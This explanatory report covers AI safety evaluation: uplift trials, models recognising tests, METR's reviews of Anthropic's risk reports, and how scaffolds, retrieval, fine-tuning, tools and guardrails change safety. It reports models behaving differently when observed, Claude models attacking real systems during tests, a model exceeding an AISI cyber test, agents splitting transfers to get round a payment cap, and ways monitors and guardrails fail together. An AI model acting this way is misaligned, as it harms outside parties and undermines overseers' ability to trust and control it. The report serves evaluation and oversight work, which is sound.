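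The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI tools, and 77 to use the internet and the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals, a fully equipped laboratory and a list of materials, some irrelevant, but no instructions beyond safety training. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

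The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The AI group showed some signs of benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, and they typically finished about six days sooner. More of them also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the weeks, the AI users came to think less of AI's help, while people without AI grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

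The trial's finding of no significant difference is weaker evidence than it sounds. Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but so few did that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled the results from all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is fairly good evidence against a very large effect for those models and users, but it doesn't rule out a modest one.

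AI helps beginners much more with work done on a computer than with work in the laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy on a set of biology tests from about 5% to over 17%. A developer that had run only this kind of test could easily have expected a bigger effect in the laboratory than Hong and colleagues found.

One explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing and watching. Another is that beginners cannot recognise a bad answer or think of the right follow-up question. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans), a later analysis of the participants' conversations, adds the simpler explanation that the models often gave wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

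That makes the trial a poor guide to the risk from current models, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. It also fell short of measuring harm, because the participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one project, and none of them was trying to hurt anyone. Its finding about method has held up better. Developers could not tell from a model's high score on a written test how much a beginner could do with it.

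### Why tendencies are harder to test

Besides what a model can do when it tries (its abilities), an evaluator can test what it does when it has a choice (its tendencies), such as whether it cheats on a hard task or exceeds its instructions to finish one. To test a tendency, the evaluator sets up a situation in which the model could misbehave and counts how often it does. The count is a guide to real use only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

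Models can increasingly recognise alignment evaluations, which test whether they behave as intended. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases, one model considered that it might be in such an evaluation.

When a model suspects that it is being tested, its good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence that it will behave well elsewhere. The model might have behaved just as well without that suspicion, but the evaluator cannot tell.

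Some direct evidence suggests that models adjust to their audience. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that researchers at the non-profit laboratory Transluce gave leading models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI company. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer models no longer did, so evaluators lost one way to detect that recognition.

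Misbehaviour in a test can be ambiguous too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected to the internet. Attacking a real server in the belief that it is simulated is harmful, but it doesn't necessarily show that the model would attack a server it knew to be real.

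Evaluators disagree about the value of sampling a model's ordinary conversations. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that sampling ordinary conversations does not reveal new problems before they happen. Both seem right. Real conversations are more natural than tests, but few take place outside the company before release, and a sample may miss rare misbehaviour entirely.

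### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic shows how far an outside reader can answer these questions. It covered the misalignment section of Anthropic's report. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims or behaves in ways its developer did not intend. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low, up from "very low" in its previous report.

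Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues through a chain of eight claims. These include the claims that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they have hidden from testers, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. The report also claims that if a model did try to cause a catastrophe, monitoring and other safeguards would probably reduce the harm, although Anthropic called this only "somewhat likely" for the most pervasive kind of unnoticed misalignment.

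Anthropic gave four arguments for the claim about unnoticed misalignment, based on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately bad training, its knowledge of the actual training, and its tests of the finished models. From each argument alone, it concluded that such misalignment was "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and from all four together that it was "very unlikely". Several modest arguments can add up to a strong one if they have different weaknesses. But if models recognise tests, the experience with earlier models and the tests of new ones could both mislead in the same way. Anthropic lists this among its limitations, as well as the possibility that models have stronger hidden abilities than it believes.

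Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called relatively lightweight. They based it solely on the internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after its comments.

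Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mostly for a different reason. They put more weight on the limits of the models' abilities than on the safeguards or on training the models to behave well. They thought the models probably could not have caused a catastrophe even if misaligned.

The internal report included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Monitoring was central to the argument because Anthropic relied on it to limit the damage if its view of the models turned out to be wrong.

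The reviewers could not rule out misalignment, and they called the report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling it out. Perhaps more seriously, they doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Suppose a method gives a result of "low risk" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high. That result then raises the odds that the risk is low by a factor of only about 1.2. If the method wrongly gave "low risk" in just 10% of high-risk cases, the same result would raise the odds by a factor of 9.5.

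The argument from limited ability applied only to the models that Anthropic had in July, and a stronger model would need a new argument. It also depends on the claim that models are not hiding abilities, which again raises the problem of interpreting failed tests.

METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic relied partly on evidence that did not exist before release. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the same model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field helped persuade it.

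Evidence from use is helpful, and developers can often gather it by releasing a model to a few customers first. But on the day a model is first released, an evaluator has only the tests, the developer's records and the history of earlier models.

### Testing by government institutes

AISI has tested leading models for three years in partnership with their developers and other government bodies, including a US centre now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Government testers can call on expertise that private evaluators may lack, and they do not depend on the developers for income.

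The UK AISI's cyber tests measure what a model can do without the safeguards that apply to ordinary customers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes one such test, in which AISI asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off, and AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, as a real attacker would have.

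In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI had set out to measure an ability and also found evidence of a tendency, in a situation that was partly real. The software firm cannot use the result to estimate how often a refund agent built on such a model would exceed its instructions, because the agent would have a different task, fewer tools and the usual safeguards. The result does show that the model was capable of such behaviour, and no number of test runs without it would disprove that.

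The incident also showed that a realistic test can itself cause harm. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. Its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made before resuming most of its testing at the end of September: tighter control of internet access, monitoring while tests run, and a review of test design. The restrictions that protect outsiders may also make a test easier for a model to recognise as a test, or less like a real attack.

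Testing just before release may also come too late for some risks. A developer's staff and its automated agents can use a model for months before customers do. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks are emerging during development. AISI wants to work out better technical practices with developers and says it is not seeking to impose requirements on them.

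### What outside evaluators add, and what they depend on

There is good evidence that outside scrutiny finds things the developer has missed. When Anthropic first looked for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems, it scanned roughly 141,000 records of test runs and found three. The company itself found a fourth in August, when assembling records to share with METR led it to a set that its first search had overlooked. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million records and found no others of similar severity.

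Reviewers also catch errors of reasoning. In its May review, METR noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a small survey as a "no", which favoured the company's conclusion. This could have been an honest mistake, since people tend to check a result less carefully when it is the one they hoped for.

Deeper access can change an assessor's conclusions. In August, Anthropic publicly estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by a factor of less than two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, agreed that catastrophic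 risk had been low in July but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The public could not check most of the reasoning behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators freely stated their broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern. METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had taken place and to describe the important ones, but readers still have to trust its judgement about evidence they cannot see.

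Developers also decide much of what evaluators see. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that the terms of access usually come from individual contracts that the public rarely sees, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. The power to veto publication can affect a review even if the developer never uses it. Jurkovic and colleagues published a critical review that Anthropic could have blocked, which suggests that they did not soften their conclusions to please the company. But if a company does block a review, the public may never learn that it existed.

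In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave METR staff access to its internal systems much like that of employees, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026). Evaluators with that access can ask questions and follow up on the answers. In the interview with Krywko, Chiodo argued that auditors need people more than documents, and that a million documents are no better than none without anyone to explain them. He also warned that auditors who have a desk at the company and join the Friday drinks may find it hard to criticise people who have become their friends.

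METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those employees. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, is too small, and has no authority that Anthropic could not take away. Under the standards that apply to accountants, many METR staff might have to recuse themselves.

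METR can publish a warning but cannot halt a training run, so the criticism that it lacks authority is persuasive if the aim is to stop a company from doing something dangerous. The criticism is less persuasive as a reason to ignore METR's reviews, which contain specific and sometimes embarrassing criticisms. Without METR's access, outsiders would know less about the models. The influence of social ties is harder to judge, because readers cannot see any criticisms that METR decided against making.

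*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes remedies including public disclosure of financial relationships, a waiting period before people move between companies and auditors, and standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. These would help with conflicts of interest over money and careers. They would not supply more evaluators, and Chiodo thinks an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team. The developer would also still control access unless something other than goodwill required it to let auditors in.

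## Why can a safe model become part of an unsafe system?

Suppose the AI company's model has passed every test that its developer and outside evaluators could devise. The software firm then writes instructions for it, connects it to the retailer's documents, fine-tunes it on old support chats, gives it a payment function and adds a filter. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, while the other steps change only what it receives or what happens to its output. After any of these changes, the earlier test results may no longer hold.

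It is hard to predict how much a model's safety will change when it becomes part of a larger system. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models on their own and inside three scaffolds, which are programs that call a model several times to work through a task. Four benchmarks measured social bias, truthfulness, flattery of the user's opinions, and whether the models refused the right requests. Across 60,112 scored answers, the scaffold that gave the model simple tools, such as a calculator, and the one that had a second copy of the model criticise the first answer each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 percentage points. The scaffold that split each question into parts for separate calls to the model lowered it by 7.3 points.

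Some of that fall may not reflect worse behaviour. The splitting usually removed the multiple-choice options, and Gringras found that asking and scoring the same questions in an open-ended form could move a safety score by about 5 to 20 points. The average also combined opposite effects on different models. When the scaffold split the questions, Claude Opus 4.6 gave flattering answers more often, by 16.8 points, while Llama 4 did so less often, by 18.8 points. A software firm that knew only the average could have expected its model to get worse when it would improve, or the reverse.

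### Instructions

Standing instructions like the refund agent's, which engineers call a system prompt, can make a model refuse more often without making it better at telling which requests it should refuse. Similarly, turning up a smoke alarm's sensitivity makes it catch more fires but also go off more often for burnt toast. Only a better sensor would catch more fires without more false alarms.

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applied this distinction to 13 models, keeping the test questions fixed and varying the instructions. The instructions mainly changed how readily the models refused. Clearer instructions made them refuse more readily but did not reliably improve how well they told safe requests from unsafe ones. If the software firm tells its agent to be alert to fraud, the agent will probably turn down more fraudulent claims and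 more honest ones. The developer's published refusal rate would not predict either change, because it was measured under instructions different from the firm's.

Many integrators also give the model a character, such as a cheerful shop assistant, which can have mixed effects on safety. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models with an assigned persona at first complied with more harmful requests and refused more harmless ones than the same models without a persona. As the conversation went on, they refused more of the harmful requests and behaved more like the models without a persona. A test using only single messages would have missed that change. The effect also depends on the character. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), a "Safety Monitor" persona raised the refusal rate on one set of attacks from 53.2% to 70.9%, although, as the title indicates,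 expert personas also reduced accuracy.

### Retrieved documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system looks up documents, such as the retailer's returns policy, and adds them to the user's question. A model tends to invent less when these documents contain the answer than when it relies on what it learned in training, but even trustworthy documents may not make it safer in other ways.

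An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) tested that expectation on eleven models in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*. They asked each model 5,592 harmful questions, first alone and then with five paragraphs that a search program had picked from English Wikipedia. An automated judge labelled the answers. Eight of the models gave unsafe answers much more often with the paragraphs. Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe answers, for example, rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

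Harmful documents explain only a small part of the increase. Only 5.3% of the sets of paragraphs contained a harmful answer, and Llama-3-8B still answered unsafely 7.9% of the time when the set was harmless. In one case, a model turned a passage about police use of GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. In others, models added harmful details from their training, despite instructions to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that refusal behaviour doesn't carry over because requests to summarise documents are too unlike the requests in safety training, but they did not test this.

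*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) reports more mixed results from a more controlled experiment, in which the researchers chose the documents themselves instead of relying on a search program. They put harmful questions to five open models under four conditions: no documents, a document containing the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless documents. All five models gave the most harmful answers when the documents contained the answer. With documents that were only on the same topic, three models were about as safe as they had been with no documents, or safer, while Phi-4 was slightly less safe and Qwen-2.5 was noticeably less safe. Every model was safest with random documents.

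That last result is mildly reassuring for the refund agent, because a returns policy has little to do with weapons or malware. The risk would be greater if the software firm connected a shared folder containing a staff guide on how fraudsters fake receipts. The agent might then explain how to fake a receipt to a customer who asked the right question. The developer could not have tested for this because it never had the folder.

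### Fine-tuning

Integrators fine-tune a model to teach it a task or a style, usually with examples that seem harmless. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open chat models, using five harmless datasets. In 84 of these versions, the share of harmful requests that the model carried out rose by at least ten percentage points.

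The type of data made a large difference. Three datasets consisted of general or programming instructions with helpful answers, and most models trained on them refused less. The other two, mathematics word problems and medical exam questions, mostly left refusals intact. The original Llama-3.1-8B refused to explain how to rob a bank. After training on 1,600 general examples, it began a step-by-step plan, but after training on the same number of mathematics examples, it still refused.

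This pattern has exceptions. Mathematics training weakened refusals in OLMo-2-13B by 23 to 35 points. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on medical exam questions substantially weakened refusals in Llama-3.1-8B, whereas Cao and colleagues found that the same dataset barely affected that model. Different training settings may explain the disagreement. Results also vary by chance. When Cao and colleagues repeated each training run three times with different random starting values, the share of harmful requests that the model carried out differed by as much as 26 points between repeats. So even if the software firm retrains its agent on the same data with the same settings, it can't assume that last month's safety test still applies.

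The 50,000 old support chats that the software firm might use are probably more like the general instructions than the mathematics, because they mostly show people being obliging. But this is only a guess based on the type of data, and the firm would have to test the fine-tuned model to find out.

Fine-tuned models that refused less still represented harmful and harmless requests differently. Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each original model's internal state to tell the two kinds of request apart, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. The classifier separated them almost perfectly at the end of the user's request in all 138 versions, including one that carried out 91.7% of harmful requests. The separation was smaller just before the model began its answer, and it had shrunk most in the versions that had become most compliant. This result shows that the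 models still contain information about which requests are harmful, though they may not use it. It suggests that a repair should aim to restore refusals rather than teach the models that information again.

### Tools

A model without tools can talk about a forbidden payment but can't make one until the software firm connects a payment function. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) compared these two situations in a simulated bank, whose rules capped each transfer at $1,000 and prohibited splitting a larger sum to get round the cap. Two open models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, received the same rules and the same ordinary business requests with and without a transfer function. None of the requests was an attempt to trick the models.

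Without the function, Llama 3.1 never advised breaking the rules. Mistral 7B did so in 2% to 18% of cases for three kinds of request, although the paper's abstract credits both models with perfect compliance. With the function, both models often made or attempted forbidden transfers:

| Type of request | Llama 3.1 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain transfer | 63% | 0% |
| Transfer described vaguely, for example as an internal correction | 85% | 76% |
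| Transfer that needs arithmetic first | 82% | 57% |
| Transfer with a claim of administrator authority | 44% | 26% |
| Emergency | 12% | 18% |

In one example, a model without tools refused to move $2,000 and cited the limit. When given the transfer function, it made two transfers of $1,000. The refund agent could fail in the same way. Code that compares each payment with the $150 limit would stop a $290 refund but allow two refunds of $145.

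Yu and colleagues also measured attempted and completed violations separately. In some runs the simulated bank blocked forbidden transfers and recorded the attempts, and in others it let them through. For requests that needed arithmetic, Llama 3.1 attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of cases when the bank blocked such transfers, and completed one in 41% of cases when the bank allowed them. These figures come from separate runs, so the difference between them does not show how many payments were blocked. Still, an assessor who looked only at the money lost would miss attempts that could succeed if a later update removed the block.

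Both models are well behind the best of 2026, so these percentages are a poor guide to current products. Responsible AI Labs, which makes a guardrail for AI agents, tested newer models. In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 did better than the older GPT-5.2 on written answers, falling below the company's threshold 9.4% of the time against 17.0%. But GPT-5.3 did worse in 400 scenarios with tools, taking an unsafe action 16.8% of the time against 8.0% for GPT-5.2. OpenAI designed GPT-5.3 for coding agents, which may have made it more inclined to act in general.

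The company has an interest in showing that text tests are not enough, and its two tests measured rather different things. The text score covered qualities such as transparency and inclusivity as well as safety. It also left out GPT-5.2's answers on programming and customer support, because too few were usable. However, GPT-5.3 did better in all four subject areas where both models had results, so the missing answers do not explain its higher text score.

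### Guardrails and the sum that goes wrong

Guardrails help, but one that works well with one model may do little for another. In the same experiment, Verma and colleagues checked each action before it ran and let the model revise a blocked plan. This reduced unsafe actions across four models from 10.6% to 7.1%, without lowering the share of tasks completed. A simpler check, which looked only at the model's text, cut unsafe actions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 8.0% to 2.4%, but those by GPT-5.3 only from 16.8% to 14.0%.

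Multiplying a model's error rate by a filter's gives their combined error rate only if their errors are independent. Suppose 10,000 unsafe requests reach the refund agent. The model alone errs on 2% of them, or 200, and the filter alone misses 10%. If the errors are independent, the filter will also miss 10% of those 200, so 20 requests, or 0.2% of the total, will get past both.

But the requests that the model handles wrongly may also be the ones the filter is most likely to miss. If the filter misses 60% of the model's errors, 120 requests get through, or 1.2%. The model and the filter each have the same error rate as before, yet the system fails six times as often. Safety engineers call the use of several layers of protection defence in depth, and *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that for AI, too, the layers' failure rates multiply only if their failures are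 independent.

If the filter is also a language model, its errors may not be independent of the main model's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Mistakes were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. Buying the model and the filter from separate suppliers may therefore help less than the software firm hopes.

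In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) found a similar overlap in safety checks on AI agents' actions, rather than in answers to exam questions. Yang compared the verdicts of several AI judges with those of 174 fixed rules, which look for patterns in an action's text, on 560 actions that a safe system would block.

| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Expected to get past both, if independent | Actually got past both |
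|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The two judges together missed nearly five times as many actions as expected from multiplying their separate miss rates, while the rules and the judge together missed almost exactly as many as expected. Yang could not determine how much of the judges' shared misses came from similar weaknesses and how much from some actions being hard to judge.

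The second row does not guarantee an integrator the same result. The rules' makers had tuned them on part of the test material, and in an unfamiliar field the rules missed 52.9% of dangerous actions. The test also involved nobody trying to evade the checks, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them. Yang also found that improving one check may not improve the combined checks. Extra rules for cloud computing cut the rules' misses by 20% but caught no dangerous actions that three AI judges together had missed.

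Adding another component, such as document retrieval, can make a guardrail less accurate. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five AI guardrails on 6,795 harmful questions and eight models' answers to them, with and without harmless Wikipedia passages added. With the passages, guardrails that screen questions reversed about 11% of their verdicts, and guardrails that screen answers reversed about 8%. Most reversals were from right to wrong, including 72% of those for questions and 64% of those in a sample of answers that the researchers checked by hand. Adding a single passage caused much of the effect.

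Together with the results of An and colleagues, this suggests one way a model and its guardrail could fail together. The same documents could make the model more likely to answer a harmful question and the guardrail more likely to approve the answer, though neither experiment measured whether both happen on the same questions. The software firm could avoid part of the problem by sending the guardrail only the customer's message and the agent's reply, but the guardrail could not then check whether the reply described the returns policy correctly.

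### Several agents

The software firm might also divide the work among several copies of the model, so that one reads the complaint, another examines the photographs and a third makes the payment. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (*Aligning AI Teams*, 2026) investigated whether a team of agents behaves as safely as a single agent that uses the same model.

In one task, the agents had to build a program that selects which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to favour. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents.

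The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower when a team built the program. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. An integrator could not have predicted these gaps by testing one agent, or by testing a team on the other task.

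Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. They had an AI model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Teams using Mythos Preview did each of these less often than the single agent. Across the five models, the three behaviours accounted statistically for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but they explained the recommender results much less well. An agent that keeps to its assigned part is following its instructions, as its developer would normally want, but nobody had assigned responsibility for the safety of the whole program.

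Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably close the gap. The most reliable remedy was to give one agent authority to fix safety problems anywhere in the program and to have the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work. The experiments used only Claude models, and the single agent's choice served as the standard, although a team that misses more patients at lower cost is still pursuing one of its two assigned goals.

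### Effects that build up across companies

Most of these experiments changed one thing at a time, but a real product combines several changes controlled by different companies. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) uses "cascade" for the way effects build up as each component passes its output to the next.

In a hypothetical case, an employee tells a company's mental-health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside AI service classifies the case as a mental-health crisis, the company's server passes a crisis plan to a language model, and the model writes a therapeutic reply. The passing remark about stress also leads to a formal report. Yet every component may have worked as its maker intended: the database found relevant messages, the outside service classified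 the case cautiously, and the model followed the plan. The maker of the outside service may not know that its classification triggers a report, and the employer cannot see how the service classifies cases.

Two changes that each improve a system's performance can work less well together than one of them alone. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) varied the standing instructions and the wording of the user's request separately. With neutral wording in both, Gemini 3 Flash caught 52.8% of the cases it should have flagged. Rewording only the request with security in mind raised the figure to 67.4%, and rewording only the instructions that way raised it to 98.5%. With both changes, it was 85.7%. Anyone who had tested the changes only separately would have expected the combination to do best.

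A test of the finished product can catch such effects, because the tester gets what the customer would get. In *Measuring What Matters*, Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) at Singapore's government technology agency test whole applications through their inputs and outputs for this reason. But the result does not identify the cause, because different faults can produce the same output. If a test customer is due $90 and receives $180, the database may have listed the coat twice, the search program may have fetched an old policy, the model may have requested the payment twice, or the payment code may have repeated a request after a delay.

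To find the cause, someone has to trace the case through each component's records or repeat it with one component changed. The software firm holds some of those records and the retailer holds others, and by then the developer may have updated the model. Neumann and Singh compare many AI products to a blended soup, in which it is hard to tell which ingredient tastes wrong, and the fault may lie in the combination. If the combination is at fault, each company could truthfully report that its own component had passed its tests, and nobody would know who should fix the product.

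Neumann and Singh's conceptual paper includes no experiments, so it cannot show how common such failures are. The Gemini 3 Flash results show that components can interact, but they cover only two pieces of text in a controlled test.

### Safer systems, and results that carry over

Integration can also make a product safer. *Jais 2* (2026), the developers' report on a family of Arabic language models, describes safety instructions that cut the larger model's unsafe answers by more than two-thirds. Some of that gain may have come from refusing more requests of every kind. Retrieval can also provide some protection. An and colleagues found that prompts written to break a model's safeguards often stopped working once the system had added documents to them.

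Some protections do not depend on the model's behaviour. Code that limits total refunds per order works the same whether the model is reliable, makes mistakes or is under an attacker's influence. Goh and colleagues point out that an application with a poor safety score may still be acceptable if users have to log in, because this makes attacks less likely. A tester who examined only the model would miss both protections.

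Mökander and colleagues wanted model audits to focus on properties that transfer predictably to products, and there is evidence that some do. In the experiment by An and colleagues, adding documents left the models' safety ranking mostly unchanged. Indira Saravanan and Fraser partly confirmed this. Phi-4 was the safest of their five models with or without documents, but Qwen-2.5 went from third safest on its own to least safe when the documents contained the harmful answer.

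A model's ability to distinguish safe requests from unsafe ones also seems fairly stable when the system prompt changes. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* found that this ability differed substantially between models, but that changing the system prompt had smaller and less consistent effects on it. The software firm could therefore usefully compare models before writing its own system prompt.

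A model's biases can also carry over into a system built on it. Earlier research found little evidence that biases persisted after a model was fine-tuned for a particular task, but *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found that they can persist when an integrator adapts the model through instructions alone, as many now do.

When a model is tested alone, unsafe results may predict the finished system's behavior better than safe ones. An and colleagues found that many of the questions a model answered unsafely on its own also got unsafe answers when it was given documents, and that adding documents caused new failures. A model that helps fraudsters when the software firm tests it alone will probably also help them inside the refund agent, unless the firm adds something to stop it. If the model refuses, the firm still has to repeat the test after adding the documents, the payment function and the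 filter.

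## What can only the integrator or the deployer find out?

The developer cannot run those repeat tests on the refund agent because it has neither the retailer's policy nor the payment code. The software firm and the retailer can together learn a good deal before launch, but they will learn the rest only once real customers are using the agent and employees are approving refunds.

### Testing the refund agent before release

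*How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), guidance from Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI), describes a procedure for testing a finished product. It adapts the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a longer set of voluntary guidelines from IMDA, the Singaporean government's media and technology authority.

The evaluator first identifies the risks by asking what the agent can do, which guardrails it has, and what would happen if they failed. Singapore AISI notes that a general chatbot might invent a historical fact, while a customer-service agent might invent a refund policy, pay the wrong refund or claim to have done something it has not. IMDA lists circumstances that make failures more likely, such as letting users type anything they like or producing so many outputs that reviewers get tired. Both apply to the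 refund agent. The retailer can add risks that no general list contains, such as mistakes during a winter sale with its own return dates.

The next step is a test environment that behaves like the live product. Testers should reach the agent the way customers do, with the same filters, tools and memory of earlier conversations, but nothing they do should affect the real business. The test version of the payment function has to respond as the real one would, including errors and delays, without moving any money. If it always confirmed the payment within a second, testers wouldn't find out what the agent tells a customer when a payment fails. The software firm has to build this environment because it holds the code, but it needs the retailer's help to fill it with plausible orders.

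As a rule of thumb, IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 test prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, with more edge cases where the stakes are higher. Evaluators can list the kinds of complaint (torn coats, late parcels, gifts without a receipt) and the kinds of customer (polite, furious, vague, dishonest), then choose cases from each combination. They should also include questions outside the agent's job, which it should decline.

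Last year's complaints are an obvious but imperfect source of test cases. If customers emailed them to a person, they probably wrote at more length than they would in a chat window. Old records may also be incomplete, and an evaluator may need to write new cases or have a language model produce variations on real ones. Some variations can also test for unfair treatment. For example, the software firm can write the same complaint once in fluent English and once in imperfect English, and compare the refunds. IMDA calls this perturbation testing.

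The evaluator should grade both the result and the steps that led to it. Suppose a customer is due $90 and receives $90. The log may still show that the agent never opened the order and relied on the customer's word, in which case it would also have paid a customer who lied. An agent can also follow every step correctly and have the payment fail. Singapore AISI also recommends comparing what an agent did with what it says it did, which would catch an agent that reports a refund it never sent.

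How strictly to grade the steps depends on the design. If the retailer requires the agent to check the order, then the policy, then the amount, a different sequence is an error. If the agent is free to choose its own steps, grading the sequence would penalise good work, and it makes more sense to check milestones, such as whether the order record ended up correct.

Finally, somebody has to decide what counts as a pass, preferably before seeing the results, so that nobody is tempted to change the standard to fit them. For some failures, one case is too many. The retailer might refuse to launch an agent that showed one customer another's address in a single test. Other failures are better judged by comparing the agent with an alternative, such as the previous version or the employees who used to do the work. If staff paid the wrong refund in 3% of cases, an agent that does so in 2% is an improvement,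 provided its errors aren't more serious.

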